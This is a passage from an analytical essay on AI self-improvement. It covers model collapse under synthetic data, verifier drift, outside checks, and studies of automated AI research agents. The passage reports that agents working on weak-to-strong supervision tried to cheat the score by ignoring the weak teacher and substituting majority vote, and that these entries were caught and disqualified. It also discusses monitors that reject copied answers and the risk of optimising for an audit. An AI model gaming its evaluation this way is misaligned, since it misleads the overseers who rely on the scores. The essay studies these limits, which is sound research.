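$$Q_{t+1}=\alpha_t P+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t,\qquad Q_t-P=(Q_0-P)\prod_{s<t}(1-\alpha_s).$$

The remaining error depends on the whole series of shares $\alpha_t$. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after 99 generations is 1% of its initial size and continues towards zero, even though the real share also approaches zero. Adding an equal batch of real data each time and keeping all earlier data produces these shares. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

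Zenil and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the model to approach $P$ despite random sampling. It requires the number of real examples per generation to grow, even if their share of the sample shrinks. In their example, the first generation uses two real examples. By the 99th, real data makes up 1% of the sample, but the sample has grown to 10,000, so that generation uses 100 real examples.

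These results agree with most of the later literature reviewed. Replacing all the data in each generation can cause model collapse, while keeping earlier data, mixing in real data or correcting the generated data can prevent it. The 2024 alarm was justified for the procedure Shumailov and colleagues studied, but not for synthetic data in general.

Filtering with a verifier can also prevent the decline and, unlike adding old data, can select the best of the new output. But repeated filtering moves the model towards whatever the verifier recognises. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good white-bread recipes but only 60% of good rye recipes, because it is worse at judging rye. If a model starts with equal numbers of each and copies the recipes that pass, white bread makes up 60% after one round and 98% after ten. Even if all the accepted recipes are good, the mix reflects which breads the verifier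 judges well rather than the variety of bread in the world.

This drift may not matter for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, but it matters much more when there are many good answers and the verifier accepts only some of them. Keeping real data in the mixture limits the drift, as would adding a second verifier that misses different ones.

Ordinary text can serve as an outside check. RPT, a 2025 method, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of existing text. The text doesn't change when the model does, so the model can't raise its reward by becoming more confident in a wrong prediction. Nemotron-CrossThink turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice problems that a program can mark. Both methods provide enormous numbers of outside checks without new human labels, but they reward a model for matching what somebody wrote, which may not be true.

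### Is there a smallest sufficient amount?

In principle, these signals can be compared in bits of information. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit if both outcomes are equally likely. If only 1% of a model's answers are right, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits, because the verdict is nearly always no. The correct answer to an AIME problem can carry almost ten bits.

Bits work fairly well as a unit in the simulation. Selecting one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the learner starts with eight, so it should need about 5.5 more. When it chose its questions well, it needed five on average. The agreement is only rough, because the rules aren't equally likely and some bits reveal less than others. A true exchange rate would require knowing how many possibilities remain and how far each piece of evidence narrows them down.

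Nobody can count the possibilities that remain for a language model, and bits don't convert into accuracy at a fixed rate. A label that confirms a correct majority answer changes nothing in training, while a label that overturns a wrong one may correct a tendency that affects thousands of other problems. The same number of labels therefore may or may not prevent a collapse, as the experiment with 20% of the problems showed.

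The required accuracy of the signal varies just as much. Gupta and Joshi cite *VerifyBench* (2026), in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet Qwen2.5-7B tolerated random reversals of the signal on 40% of its questions, and weighted votes helped even with a tool whose confirmations were mostly wrong. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a signal is good enough.

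The timing of outside checks also matters. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, using the answer key only in the final round was enough, whereas preventing the "python" collapse required correct verdicts at every second step. Wang and colleagues, who ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, propose stopping self-training when their measure of novelty stays below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds, after which training can continue on outside data. This would reserve labels for when self-assessment no longer provides useful training.

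Gupta and Joshi conclude that a small amount of outside verification closes most of the gap between self-generated rewards and true labels. Their three examples support this for mathematics with checkable answers, but the "small" amount differs in each: one proof attempt per group of samples, labels for a fifth of the problems, and an unreliable tool applied to the votes. All three amounts worked, but none is a proven minimum. To find the minimum for a particular model and task, researchers would have to reduce the outside signal until accuracy on separate problems fell, using runs long enough for a collapse to appear.

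## What happens in research, where much of the work has no checker?

AI research is a harder test for self-improvement than mathematics or programming, because one project mixes work that a program can score with work that people have to judge. A program can check whether code runs and record the number an experiment produces. A paper's claims are only partly checkable, because someone can rerun the experiments but must still judge whether they support the conclusion. The choice of question is hardly checkable, because the results of one project don't show what a different project would have found.

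All three parts appear in a project described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector was meant to warn when new data differ so much from the old that the predictions may be unreliable. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and graphics processors for its experiments.

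The agent handled the code and experiments well. It found out why four rented machines kept crashing, and when one result seemed to overturn its findings, it traced the reversal to a statistical error. Its claims were much weaker. It tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Even if every number in the paper is right, that conclusion doesn't follow from six failures. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem for a paper of his own, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

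People had chosen the question, but the agent in effect replaced it when it stopped looking for a detector and set out to explain why there wasn't one. It had about 110 hours left then, and it could not determine from its results whether trying a seventh approach would have been a better use of that time.

### Research with a score

Agents do far better on research problems when someone has defined a numerical score for success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model has to learn from a weaker model whose labels are often wrong. This setup represents a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

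The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{a_{\mathrm{student}}-a_{\mathrm{weak}}}{a_{\mathrm{strong}}-a_{\mathrm{weak}}}.$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\mathrm{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $a_{\mathrm{student}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help. If these are 60%, 80% and 75%, the score is 0.75.

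Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit as many attempts as they liked and saw the score each time, so selecting the best attempt probably inflated the final figure somewhat. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another top method worked on mathematics but made results on code worse.

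Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that it was one that had scored 0.78. Either way, a method that closes most of the gap between two small models may not improve a large one.

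The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. This majority vote may well raise accuracy, but it doesn't show how to learn from a weak supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic stresses that it picked this research problem because it has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

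*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study that used more scores and made them harder to cheat. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new training method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores.

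The geometric mean gives low scores to methods that help on only some benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 30% on all three has a geometric mean of 30%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions didn't count. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

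For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not generalise in this way. The people who chose and validated the benchmarks therefore deserve some of the credit for the success.

For seven of the failures, the study also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so any valid improvement was enough to win.

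A smaller experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the comparison is weak evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

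Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept most of these limits. They add that they didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals". The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

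The restriction is important because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research becomes dangerous where people can't judge it well and so miss its errors. A benchmark can't help there until somebody knows what it should measure.

### Research that experts have to judge

For open-ended questions, Kirgis and colleagues replaced the score with the judgment of people who knew the subject. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's version as conference reviewers. The table detector received 1 out of 6 and the agent's version of the other paper, on controlling the personas that language models adopt, received 2, which are both clear rejections.

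The reviewers liked the agents' literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but the agents responded poorly when an idea failed. Both tested their most ambitious hypothesis with small or artificial datasets, dropped it too soon and moved on to something less interesting. Neither made a fundamental change of direction after the first ten hours or so, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

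Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over about 15 rounds. The reviewer's final reports raised most of the experts' main objections, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it. They also admit that both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

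The study covers only two projects, so it can't show how often agents fail. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed. The core team also discloses that some of its members publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is close. A repeat of the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses, so a fault in one model or its software is a less likely explanation. The study is still good evidence that competent engineering doesn't guarantee competent research.

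An agent's research can also look better than it is when reviewers read only the finished paper. Chen, Wang and Qu describe ResearchArena, in which automated reviewers gave the best agent's manuscripts about the same scores as the average human submission to ICLR, another AI conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results, and a further review by people, showed that these scores were too high.

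### Judging an idea before testing it

The agents could have used a reliable judge of proposals to decide which ideas to keep. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models as judges. They turned 1,099 ICLR submissions into proposals by removing the results, then asked the models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They based the correct answers on the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, using only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and leaving out those with middling scores.

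They used an ordinary prompt and a strict one, which told the model to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the share of sound and unsound proposals that a model approved.

| Model | Sound, ordinary prompt | Unsound, ordinary prompt | Sound, strict prompt | Unsound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
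| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models approved nearly three quarters of the unsound proposals. People had written the proposals, so the models can't have been favouring their own work. The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more of everything. On average, the difference between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals, which is the learning signal $J$ from the discussion of faulty checkers, fell from 0.18 to 0.16. Claude Opus 4.6 did become better at telling good proposals from bad ones, but GPT-5.4 rejected them all. A reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both of Kirgis and colleagues' papers, even though it can't tell good work from bad.

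The labels have a weakness, since the conference reviewers had seen the results and the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so nobody knows how well people would do at this task.

Models can spot gross errors. When the team altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. They have more trouble with subtler flaws. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

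### What the laboratories measure

Outsiders can't run such tests on most research inside AI companies, so they have to rely on the companies' own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision in these cases, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution.

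Even an accurate share would not measure the speed of progress. If 26% of a fixed amount of work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The share can also rise because Claude does work that nobody would otherwise have done. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's separate finding that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of progress.

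OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Because people direct the work, a system can meet the definition without being able to decide what to do after an idea has failed, a skill that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

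Faster researchers don't necessarily make research faster, because progress may also depend on computing power. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study by Whitfill and Wu of four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one of the study's models, research labour could replace computing power, so automated researchers could speed up progress without more of it. In another, which accounted for the size of the largest training runs, both were necessary, so a shortage of chips would limit progress however many automated researchers there were.

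It also matters which kinds of research get faster. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 report on the economics of self-improvement in which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a speed-up in narrow abilities from one across the full range of research work. Cunningham's group calls for more data on how AI systems compare with human researchers across that range.

### Can the choice of question become checkable?

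One answer is to judge research questions by what they later lead to. Nobody can tell today which of a hundred questions is best, but in a few years some will have led to useful results, and a model could train on that record. Researchers have begun to do this with crude measures. According to Ho and colleagues, the Hindsight benchmark scores ideas by their later citations and publication venue. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to predict whether an experiment will work, so that agents can reserve expensive runs for the most promising ideas.

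Anthropic adds that good taste may matter less when experiments take few resources, because agents can try many ideas and keep those that work. The two studies with scores give this some support. In the first, the agents made much faster progress when people gave each one a different starting direction. In the second, 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 without one. But in both studies people had chosen the problem and how to score it, so the agents showed taste in choosing methods but not in choosing questions.

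Later outcomes also provide only a partial check on a model's judgement. If a laboratory pursues the ten questions that a model ranks highest out of a hundred, it will eventually learn which of those ten were bad, but it won't learn whether the model ranked a good question too low unless someone else pursues it. The laboratory could reduce this problem by pursuing a few of the rejected questions at random, though this would take some of its resources. Citations also reward popularity, and the published record leaves out most failed experiments.

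Chen, Wang and Qu give a different answer. They agree that judging a proposed direction is a form of verification and may improve with better data, but they argue that somebody must first decide which questions to consider, and later notice when a question is no longer worth pursuing even though the scores are still rising. A loop can have a reliable checker, steady progress and varied ideas and still be working on the wrong problem. They call this frame lock-in, and it is hard to detect because every measurement inside the loop looks good.

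The ten alignment failures are a good example. Agents can reduce deception on a benchmark because people had already recognised deception as a problem and built ways to measure it. If a new model had an eleventh failure that nobody had thought of, all ten scores could improve while that failure got worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this and propose a model that predicts new failures from those of earlier generations, which would help with failures that resemble old ones.

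A system can sometimes detect that its score has become misleading. A-Evolve-Training, which ran several rounds of experiments on training a language model, found that its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an outside measure did not improve. It then began to treat a high internal score as a warning. The system could detect the problem only because it had the outside measure for comparison, and people had chosen that measure as well.

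The two answers overlap, because Chen, Wang and Qu also want to use later outcomes. They propose testing whether a system abandons a line of work whose scores are still improving, and then checking whether later results justify the decision. No such benchmark exists yet. One could show whether a system changes direction well by a given standard, such as safer models or faster training. But somebody would still have to choose the standard, because later results can't be judged as successes without one.
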